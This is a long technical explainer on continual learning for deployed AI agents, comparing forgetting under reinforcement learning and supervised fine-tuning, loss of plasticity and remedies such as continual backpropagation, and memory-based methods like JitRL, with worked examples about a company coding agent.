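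### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Suppose a bug has two correct fixes. The coding agent writes the first with probability 0.6, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong patch with probability 0.3. The company's engineers have always preferred the second fix, so every example in the SFT data uses it.

In reinforcement learning, the agent samples its own patches and the tests reject the wrong ones. Among the patches that survive, the two fixes still appear in the ratio 6 to 1. A policy that matches them gives probability 6/7 to the first fix and 1/7 to the second. Both probabilities have grown by the same factor, 1/0.7, so

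$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \tfrac{6}{7}\ln\tfrac{1}{0.7} + \tfrac{1}{7}\ln\tfrac{1}{0.7} = \ln\tfrac{1}{0.7} \approx 0.36$$

SFT moves all the probability to the second fix, a shift of $\ln(1/0.1) = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Both policies pass every test, but SFT has moved the agent more than six times as far by this measure. If the engineers had preferred the first fix, the shift from SFT would have been only $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$.

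Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the correct samples and discarding the rest always gives the fully correct policy closest to the one that produced them. Under further conditions, they show that repeating this process leads to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent. This preference for the nearest solution is what they call RL's Razor.

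The proof and the forgetting law use opposite directions of the divergence. The proof uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which averages over the trained model's answers. The law, like the calculated labels, uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the original model's answers. In the example, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ is infinite for both trained policies, because the original model wrote wrong patches and the trained policies never do. Real training leaves a little probability on every answer. If the reweighted policy still gives 0.01 to wrong patches, and the imitating policy gives 0.01 to wrong patches and 0.01 to the first fix, the divergences are about 0.78 and 3.25, respectively. Both directions rank the two policies the same way here, and on the digit task the proof's direction predicted forgetting almost as well as the law's, with an $R^2$ of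 0.93.

The proof also idealises training by assuming that each round of updates moves the policy nearly all the way to the surviving samples, and that the set of representable policies has a convenient shape. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second assumption. Ordinary policy-gradient training takes small steps. If the agent had a separate adjustable score for each patch, every step would raise the first fix more than the second, because the agent writes it more often, and the ratio would climb above 6 to 1. The higher ratio would have little effect on the divergence, since even a policy that always wrote the first fix would be only 0.51 from the original. It could matter more to a company that wants its agent to know several solutions.

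A more serious limit appears when the model almost never finds a correct answer. If the only correct fix had a probability of 0.001, every successful policy would be at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the original, and reinforcement learning would have no nearby solution to converge to. It might not learn at all, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail.

### Negative examples, KL penalties and fresh data

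GRPO differs from SFT in several ways, so its advantage could have another cause. Song Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and they attributed this to learning from failures. GRPO makes below-average answers less probable, whereas SFT trains only on good ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the chemistry questions by separating the two features. One method sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones. It used no negative examples but behaved much like GRPO. Another method compared correct and incorrect answers that other models had written, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In this test, the results depended on whether the answers came from the current model, as they do in on-policy training.

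Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety questions. A much larger Llama model supplied the answers for SFT. They also ran REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method that doesn't compare each answer with its group's average. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

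| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8, 7.7 | 8.6, −0.1 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7, 2.9 | 6.4, −0.6 | 11.9, −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

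REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little on two of the three tasks. On the third, instruction following, it learned less and forgot more, so GRPO's comparison of each reward with the group's average may help somewhat there. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

These results contradict the common expectation that SFT preserves old skills better than reinforcement learning does. The expectation comes from their training objectives. SFT minimises the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ from an ideal policy $\pi^*$, which penalises the model for missing anything the ideal policy does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which allows the model to concentrate on one kind of good answer and leave out others.

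Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which bell curves stand for skills. If the model is a single bell curve, it can learn the new skill only by moving away from the old one. To gain 0.9 of overlap with the new skill, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and reinforcement learning lost 0.70, as the common expectation predicts. If the model starts with two curves, one of them already on the old skill, reinforcement learning can move the other towards the new skill and leave the first almost unchanged. SFT moved probability away from the old skill and lost 0.12 of its overlap with it. A language model presumably resembles the second case more, since it has many separate skills, but the simulation is an illustration and proves nothing about real networks.

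Fully on-policy data takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues tested a method that uses less compute, in which the model writes a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data and then imitates the correct ones. This reached about the same accuracy as SFT or better, with little or no forgetting. Answers that the original model had written before training were not enough. The answers therefore have to be regenerated as the model changes, but not at every step.

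Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that divergence from the original model did not always predict how much a model forgot. Both groups support on-policy data as a remedy, but the proposed explanation for why it works is now less certain.

### Forgetting on less familiar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that the earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues trained their model on datasets published two to seven years before the model itself, so its earlier training may have included similar material. A model presumably retains a skill more easily if it has been trained on that skill before.

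Their benchmark, MRCL, consists of five tasks that combine images and text, from datasets released between May and October 2025. A model learns medical pictures first, then finding the shortest route on a map, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The researchers chose tasks on which the untrained model scored poorly and gave the correct answers a low probability. They trained every weight of Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights. Converted into backward transfer, in percentage points, their results are:

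| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −27.8 | −28.1 | −25.0 |
| GRPO | −14.5 | −13.6 | −11.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | −8.1 | −8.2 | not reported |
| GSPO, a later variant of GRPO | −18.5 | −17.7 | −17.3 |
| CPO, the authors' own method | −14.4 | −3.0 | −2.2 |

Reinforcement learning does forget here, but only about half to two-thirds as much as SFT. General abilities also declined. The 4-billion-weight model's average score on a set of outside tests fell from 59.5 before training to 53.1 with GRPO, 50.9 with GSPO and 44.9 with SFT.

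The SFT models learned to give bare answers while the others wrote out their reasoning first, so the comparison with SFT is not fully controlled. A large part of the forgetting also comes from one task, finding routes. With GSPO, the smallest model found 68.0% of the routes just after learning the task but only 20.6% at the end, a drop that accounts for almost two-thirds of its total forgetting. A route counts only if every step is right, so a small change in accuracy per step causes a large change in the score. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 completes about 60% of ten-step routes, and at 0.85 it completes about 20%. Even if the underlying drift was modest, the result is relevant to agents that take long sequences of actions, because a coding agent that becomes slightly less reliable at each command may fail most of its long jobs.

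### Measuring drift on the old tasks

Luo and colleagues think the forgetting law is based on the wrong inputs, because it uses those of the new task. A model forgets an earlier task when its behaviour on that task changes, and this change may not show up in its behaviour on the new task.

The two-weight model from the previous section solved task A at (1, 1), and both (0, 1) and (0, 2) solve task B. If we again treat the output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, the divergence on B's input is 0.5 for both solutions, because both change that output from 1 to 0. On A's input, the divergence is 0.5 for (0, 1), which has forgotten A, and 0 for (0, 2), which still solves A. The forgetting law uses the divergence on B's input, so it predicts the same forgetting for both solutions. It can still work well in practice if training tends to change the outputs on old and new tasks together,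 which is more likely when their inputs are similar.

Measured on the old task, the divergence gives a guarantee. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy just after learning the old task, $\pi$ the policy after more training, and $\eta_{\text{old}}$ the average reward on the old task. Luo and colleagues show that

$$|\eta_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi, \pi)}$$

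Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi, \pi)$ is the average divergence per token along answers that the old policy would write to old questions. The proof has three steps. The average reward can change by at most $B$ times the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to at most the square root of half the divergence between the policies. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences for its tokens.

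The bound is weak for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, ruling out a drop in reward of more than 0.1 requires an average divergence of at most 0.00002 per token. The bound is useful mainly for showing that divergence is the quantity to control.

This also explains why the KL penalty in GRPO protects imperfectly against forgetting, since developers compute it on the current task. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to prevent forgetting and makes learning worse, but their results are more mixed. In the 4-billion-weight model, it reduced forgetting, with backward transfer rising from −13.6 to −8.2, and raised final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2%. It also reduced forgetting in the smallest model, but that model learned so much less that its final average was lower. Luo and colleagues also suggest that *RL's Razor* partly attributes low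 forgetting to the penalty, although the language models in that study trained without one.

Controlling drift on old tasks directly would require the old data, which a developer may no longer have. Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) uses the weights instead. After each task it finds the weights that moved most, on the assumption that these matter most to what the model has just learned, and adds them to a protected set $S$. During the next task it penalises any movement of those weights from their previous values $\tilde\theta_k$:

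$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S}|\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k|$$

This resembles EWC, but it estimates a weight's importance from its movement, which avoids the extra gradient calculations that EWC needs. In the larger two models, it protected 2.5% of each weight matrix after each task. Both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty mattered. Final average accuracy in the 4-billion-weight model was 55.9% with GSPO alone, 56.2% when CPO protected randomly chosen weights, 57.4% when it penalised the square of each movement, and 67.3% with the full method. CPO also kept the measured divergence on old tasks much lower than GSPO did. In the smallest model, however, CPO led to about as much forgetting as plain GRPO even though it protected 10% of each matrix, perhaps because a small model has less room for several skills. All these results come from one sequence of five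 tasks.

### Robots that hardly forgot

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) report almost no forgetting in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained the models on one simulated task after another using GRPO and a LoRA add-on, without replay or any other protection against forgetting. Success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points in the first set of tasks and 1.0 in the second, and rose by 2.4 in the third. The final success rates were 81.2%, 93.2% and 89.8%, not far below the 85.8%, 95.7% and 90.5% that the same model reached when it trained on all the tasks together. EWC reached only 66.1% on the first set because it restricted new learning. Retention also stayed high in a sequence of 30 tasks.

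The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time on the first set. All figures are percentages, and forgetting is the average loss on earlier tasks:

| Training | Final success | Forgetting | Success on tasks never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| SFT in place of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| A network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
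| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The small network performed worse than its forgetting score suggests. Its success rate fell from about 67% after its earlier training to 13%, so it had little left to forget. The large model without LoRA also finished far below its starting rate of 57%. Such a large drop suggests that training may have become unstable, in which case it reflects more than forgetting.

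LoRA's benefit here is surprising, because Marek and colleagues found that it forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning when a model learned mathematics from text. The amount of information in the training signal may explain the difference. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, each attempt ends in success or failure, which conveys at most one bit. Their 50,000 attempts therefore convey at most 50,000 bits, which is very little compared with the roughly 100 million numbers in the add-on. A text to imitate provides information at every word, which may strain the add-on's capacity.

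The low rank doesn't seem to be what protects old skills. An add-on of rank 512 changed the weight matrices in about as many independent directions, on average, as full training did (303 against 325), but forgetting was only 0.6 points. Its changes were about a tenth as large as full training's by one standard measure, and were spread more evenly across the network's layers. Hu and colleagues emphasise the evenness, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the smaller size.

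### When the claim holds

Reinforcement learning forgot less than ordinary SFT in all four studies, so that finding is fairly secure for models of up to about 8 billion weights. Whether a model can learn one task after another by reinforcement learning with almost no forgetting depends on the circumstances. LoRA isn't always necessary, since Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting with full-rank changes to the weights, but their language models learned only one new task each. The robot tasks came in long sequences but shared the same robot and the same set of movements. MRCL used a sequence of unfamiliar and very different tasks, and forgetting was large.

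Reinforcement learning is probably a safe way for the coding agent to get better at Java repairs that it already gets right some of the time. It's a riskier way to teach the agent an in-house programming language it has never seen, because the agent would first need examples to imitate, and training on them would move it far from its original policy whatever method came next. In either case the company should test the old skills directly, because the agent can lose much of them even when its policy has diverged little from the original on the new task.

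These experiments only partly cover deployment, where an agent produces its training data before each update and some of that data may come from an older version of the policy. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning from such data. Imitation succeeded when the answers were refreshed once per pass, which suggests that a short delay does little harm. It failed when the answers were collected once at the start, which shows that old logs are not an adequate substitute for fresh data.

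## Why networks stop being able to learn

After long training, a neural network can become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it is separate from forgetting. Suppose that after years of updates the coding agent still fixes Python and Java bugs as well as ever, but needs 10,000 examples to learn a language that the original model could have learned from 1,000. Tests of its old skills would not reveal the problem.

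### Two thousand image tasks and a walking robot

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of 1,000 classes of pictures from the ImageNet database, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The researchers reset its output layer before each task. The tasks did not get harder over time, so a falling score means the network was learning less well.

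The network's accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks. A preprint of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. With smaller learning rates, accuracy rose at first and declined later.

In another test, the researchers used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, which earned reward for moving forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to relearn how to walk. The robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse.

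The robot also failed when the friction stayed constant. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Experiments of this kind typically stop at 3 million steps, too early to show the collapse. According to Dohare and colleagues, the robot forgot a good way of walking, and loss of plasticity prevented it from learning one again.

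Part of the damage came from Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and with standard settings the second average changes much more slowly. If a large gradient follows a period of very small ones, the step is about $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate. With settings that make both averages equally slow, the step is about $0.01/\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$ times the learning rate. Switching to these settings helped the robot a lot, but its performance still declined over successive changes in friction.

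### What changes inside the network

A network starts with small random weights, and training gradually replaces them with weights that suit past tasks. This change can impair later learning in several ways.

Some units stop responding. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and in many networks it outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weights shift so far that the sum is negative for every input, a small change to them has no effect on the output. The gradient is then 0, and training cannot revive the unit unless its inputs change. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by comparing each unit's average activity with that of its layer:

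$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $N$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if $s_i$ is below a small threshold. In agents that learned Atari games, the share of dormant units rose throughout training. Removing these units did not affect performance, so the agents were using only part of their networks.

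The main cause seems to be that training targets keep changing. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell, but it jumped each time they shuffled the labels. Agents that estimate the value of actions face a similar problem because they calculate their targets partly from their own changing estimates. Dormant units also accumulated when such an agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but not when its targets were fixed too.

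Weights also tend to grow. Many networks normalise a layer's outputs, which means rescaling them to a standard size. Doubling the layer's weights then leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the gradient:

$$\nabla f(x; c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla f(x; \theta)$$

Once the weights have doubled in size, the same learning rate moves them half as far. *SingularClip* (2026) calls this a decay in the effective learning rate that can eventually stall learning.

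The units can also become redundant. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's outputs really use:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

where $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the total, calculated from the singular values of the matrix of outputs. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, so the four units do little more than one could. That may be enough for the current task, but it is a poor starting point for the next.

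Finally, an agent can overfit to its early experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) traces this to training on a data set that starts small and keeps growing. If the coding agent trains hundreds of times on its first 50 bugs, it may overfit to them so strongly that it learns poorly from the next 5,000. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored data improved performance, which suggests that the network, rather than the data, caused the problem.

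None of these changes fully accounts for loss of plasticity. For example, Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worsened plasticity loss without a matching change in dormant units, weight size or effective rank. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as still unknown.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error. Dohare and colleagues add a step that keeps resetting a few units to their initial random state, and they call the result continual backpropagation.

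After each ordinary update, the algorithm revises its estimate of each unit's utility:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{i,k}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's current output and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$. A unit has low utility if its output is close to zero or if its outgoing weights are.

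The algorithm then replaces a tiny fraction of the units, starting with the least useful. With a replacement rate of 0.00001 and a layer of 512 units, 0.00512 units are due for replacement at each update. The algorithm adds up these fractions and replaces one unit about every 200 updates. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the unit initially has no effect on the network's output.

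A new unit therefore also has a utility of 0, so the algorithm would immediately replace it. To prevent this, the algorithm exempts each new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, such as 1,000. During these updates, training can first give the unit useful outgoing weights and then adjust its incoming ones.

On the image tasks, a network trained with continual backpropagation maintained plasticity for at least 5,000 tasks. It was only slightly more accurate than a network trained from scratch on each task, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data instead of about 125. It had evidently kept something useful from earlier tasks. The robot, trained with continual backpropagation and a light penalty on large weights, kept improving for the full 50 million steps at constant friction and coped well with changing friction. However, the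 robot results were sensitive to the replacement rate.

### Cheaper remedies

Several simpler methods address the same problems:

| Remedy | What it does | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all weights slightly at each step | Can prevent the agent from committing to a good policy |
| Shrink and Perturb | Adds small random changes to weight decay | Works only with a narrow range of settings |
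| Normalisation | Rescales the outputs of units | Can help early but make later learning worse |
| Periodic resets | Reinitialises some or all layers | Performance drops until the network relearns |
| ReDo | Reinitialises only dormant units | Can miss units that have stopped learning |

Weight decay is the obvious first choice, since most training already uses it and it worked well on the image tasks. It worked less well for the robot, because only strong decay prevented the collapse, and that made the weights so small that the robot got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. After adding continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues could use a tenth as much decay.

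The evidence on normalisation is mixed. *SingularClip* lists it as a remedy for dormant units, but Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation eventually made loss of plasticity worse in a long sequence of digit-recognition tasks. The network with normalisation had fewer dormant units than the one without it on the early tasks, but more on the later ones.

Resets are practical only if the agent has stored enough data to relearn from. Resetting the coding agent while it is in use would also force it either to stop work until it has relearned or to submit patches from a partly untrained network.

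Sokar and colleagues developed a less drastic method, ReDo, which improved their Atari agents. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that ReDo failed on a newer kind of network with layer normalisation and connections that skip layers, because low activity no longer identified the units that had lost the ability to learn.

### The stability-plasticity trade-off

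Stability is the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity is the ability to learn new ones. They conflict because both depend on the same weights. In the robot-control models from the previous section, EWC lowered final success by about 15 percentage points by restricting new learning. Removing the penalty would presumably have let those models learn normally again, but there is no equally simple way to restore learning in a network full of dormant units.

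Old knowledge can also interfere with new learning even when nothing protects it. Dohare and colleagues describe an image-classification study by Chaudhry and others in which the network gained new outputs for each task. It did worse on later tasks, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed the old outputs, so the network itself had lost little plasticity.

One response is to use separate learners. *强化学习大本营新作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes FAME, a method from the University of Alberta. A fast learner learns each new task, and a second learner then combines the result with older knowledge. Before each task, a statistical test determines whether the fast learner starts from the combined policy, the previous task's policy or random weights. According to the article, FAME beat the alternatives on average performance, transfer and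 forgetting in video games and simulated robot tasks.

### Evidence from large pretrained models

Most of the experiments so far used small networks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time. After each cycle they trained a copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its error fell.

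At first, training on other languages generally made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually every model got worse at learning it, although the effect was fairly small. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. A power law fits the onset:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent individual tokens, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. For a billion weights, the law predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight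 languages were mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not necessary.

These results concern pretraining, and there is much less evidence about long reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model with 4 billion weights, one trained to imitate worked mathematics answers for 2 passes through the data and the other for 32. The 32-pass version scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning, 15.8% against 15.2%, but improved less during it. It had become overconfident, with an average entropy (a measure of how varied its next-word choices are) of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the 2-pass version.

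This may be partly due to a lack of exploration, since a model that writes nearly the same answer every time has few different answers to compare. But the second version also had larger gradients and smaller weight changes, which suggests that it was harder to train. Liu and colleagues report that they restored much of its ability to improve by averaging its weights with the original model's and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence.

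Two other studies suggest different reasons why reinforcement learning can stall. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that prolonged training of a language model sometimes stopped helping or sharply reduced its scores on programming problems. Progress resumed after resetting the optimizer and the reference model for the KL penalty. These resets left the model's weights unchanged, so the weights had probably not lost their plasticity. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes a shrinking range of solvable problems to interference, which arises because training on a model's own answers favours the problems it can already solve.

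The moving targets that Sokar and colleagues identified may also matter less for language models, because GRPO has no second network that learns from its own estimates, and a test suite gives the same patch the same reward even as the policy changes.

Ordinary evaluations measure what a model can do now, so they would not show how well it can still learn. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical language models with 0.6 billion weights on a two-turn game. One copy earned rewards for a particular sequence of answers, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game. The first copy improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 percentage points of expected reward. On two of the four new targets, it started behind its twin but still learned faster.

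Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the twins, so meaningful rewards had mostly helped, and arbitrary rewards had done little harm. The game is far simpler than real work, but the company could use the same method on its coding agent, regularly training a copy on an unfamiliar task and comparing its progress with the original model's. None of these studies has done this with a large model over hundreds of reinforcement learning tasks.

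### Whether forgetting is "totally curable"

Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind continual backpropagation, said in a 2026 interview that its ideas also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" (summarised on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). That year, he and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. They want to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. This aim follows from their big world hypothesis, that the world is always too large for an agent to finish learning.

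The published experiments do not show this. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, write that the method in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem". The image tasks rarely repeated, so they could not test whether the network remembered old ones. The robot is the best evidence in Sutton's favour, since it kept its ability to walk at constant friction, but it practised only that skill throughout.

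The method might even cause forgetting, because it calculates utility only from current data. Suppose some of the coding agent's units respond only to Java, and the agent then works only on Python. After 500 updates with no output, the utility of those units falls to $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%, of its original value. They become prime candidates for replacement, although the agent will need them for the next Java bug.

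However, Sutton's claim is about the ideas, which could lead to a better method. Dohare and colleagues suggest a long-term measure of utility that accounts for which units were useful in the past. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes Sutton's proposed design for an agent, in which every weight has its own learned step size. This could in principle keep important weights nearly fixed while others change. Either approach would have to predict which old skills the agent will need again, and would still face the trade-off that limited EWC.

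## Ways for a deployed agent to learn: stored experience, scheduled consolidation and live training

The coding agent can retain what it learns, such as the build tool's undocumented flag, in three ways. It can store the lesson outside its weights and look it up later. It can also move stored lessons into its weights at set times. Finally, its developer can keep training the model on users' reactions, so that it learns to use the flag because engineers reject patches without it.

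### Notes, cases and skills

An agent can store its experience as full records, as lessons or as procedures. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared systems of each kind in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest puts transcripts of past attempts into the prompt and drops the oldest when space runs out. In Reflexion, the agent writes a short critique of each attempt, noting, for example, that it needs a key before it tries the door. Agent Workflow Memory extracts sequences of actions that worked and saves them for reuse. Skill files serve the same purpose, and one for the coding agent might list the steps for releasing a Java service.

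All of these reach the model through its prompt, so they must fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If each job leaves a transcript of 20,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds only 50 transcripts. Models also tend to overlook information in long prompts.

An agent therefore has to choose what to write down. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave two Claude models a folder for notes while they played the video game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files, many of them out of date, with nearly a million characters in total. It once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 had ten files with about 43,000 characters. It recorded strategies and rules, and left out facts it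 could read off the screen, such as its position. Fable 5 won four badges and Sonnet 3.7 won one, but Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the scores don't show how much its better notes helped.

### Changing an agent's choices without training

Li and colleagues' own method, JitRL, uses stored cases to adjust the probabilities of the model's actions. After each attempt, a language model scores every step, on websites from −3 for a clearly harmful step to +3 for a clearly useful one. JitRL then stores a condensed description of the situation, the action, and the return, which is the step's score plus the discounted scores of later steps. On websites, a score two steps later counts for only 1% of its value, so later scores do little to offset a mistaken score in the stored return.

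When the agent meets a similar situation, JitRL retrieves about ten of the closest stored steps. Their average return is the estimated value of the situation. The average return of those that took action $a$, minus this value, is the estimated advantage $\hat{A}(s,a)$. The new policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta \hat{A}(s,a)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen model's policy and $\beta$ sets how strongly the memory can change it.

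Suppose a build fails, and the frozen coding agent would edit the code with probability 0.8 and clear the build cache with probability 0.2. JitRL finds nine similar failures. In six of them the agent edited the code, with an average return of 0, and in three it cleared the cache, with an average return of 1.5. The average return over all nine is 0.5, so the advantage is −0.5 for editing the code and +1 for clearing the cache. With $\beta = 1$, the two actions get weights of $0.8e^{-0.5} \approx 0.485$ and $0.2e^{1} \approx 0.544$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.47 and 0.53, so the agent is now slightly more likely to clear the cache. With $\beta = 3$, it would clear the cache about 96% of the time.

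The rule is the exact solution to a trade-off between seeking advantage and staying close to the original policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat{A}(s,a)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each action's probability to zero gives $\log \pi = \log \pi_0 + \beta\hat{A}$ plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking exponentials gives the rule.

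The solution is only as good as the advantages used to compute it. JitRL also rescales them so that the largest has size 1. If the returns in the example had been 0 and 0.015, the probabilities would have shifted just as far, with much weaker justification. Li and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as cases accumulate, but they assume that the environment stays the same and that the policy gradually stops changing. JitRL ranks cases by similarity and not by age, so the large patches that the reviewing agent accepted in March would still count in full after the vendor retrains it in April.

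### What JitRL gained and what it cost

Li and colleagues tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and let them attempt each task five times. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the fifth attempt, the frozen agent succeeded on 36.3% of tasks, an agent with past transcripts in its prompt on 43.0%, and JitRL on 51.4%. JitRL cost $290 to run, compared with $200 for the frozen agent.

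Most of this gain came from retrieving the right cases. On one of the websites, the average success rate was 39.5% for the frozen agent, 48.4% with the retrieved cases in its prompt, and 52.3% when JitRL used the same cases to adjust the probabilities.

Li and colleagues also claim that JitRL outperforms training the weights, but this depends on the comparison. WebRL is a reinforcement learning method for web agents. The website figures below are percentages of tasks solved, and those for the text adventure Zork 1 are average game scores:

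| Test | JitRL | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, different base models | 60.0 | 46.1 (WebRL) |
| Websites, same 70-billion-weight model, separate training tasks | 40.9 | 46.1 (WebRL) |
| Websites, same 8-billion-weight model, learning during the test | 33.0 | 27.3 (WebRL) |
| Zork 1, same 32-billion-weight model | 42.1 | 16.2 (GRPO) |
| Zork 1, GRPO with better settings | 42.1 | 40.7 (GRPO) |

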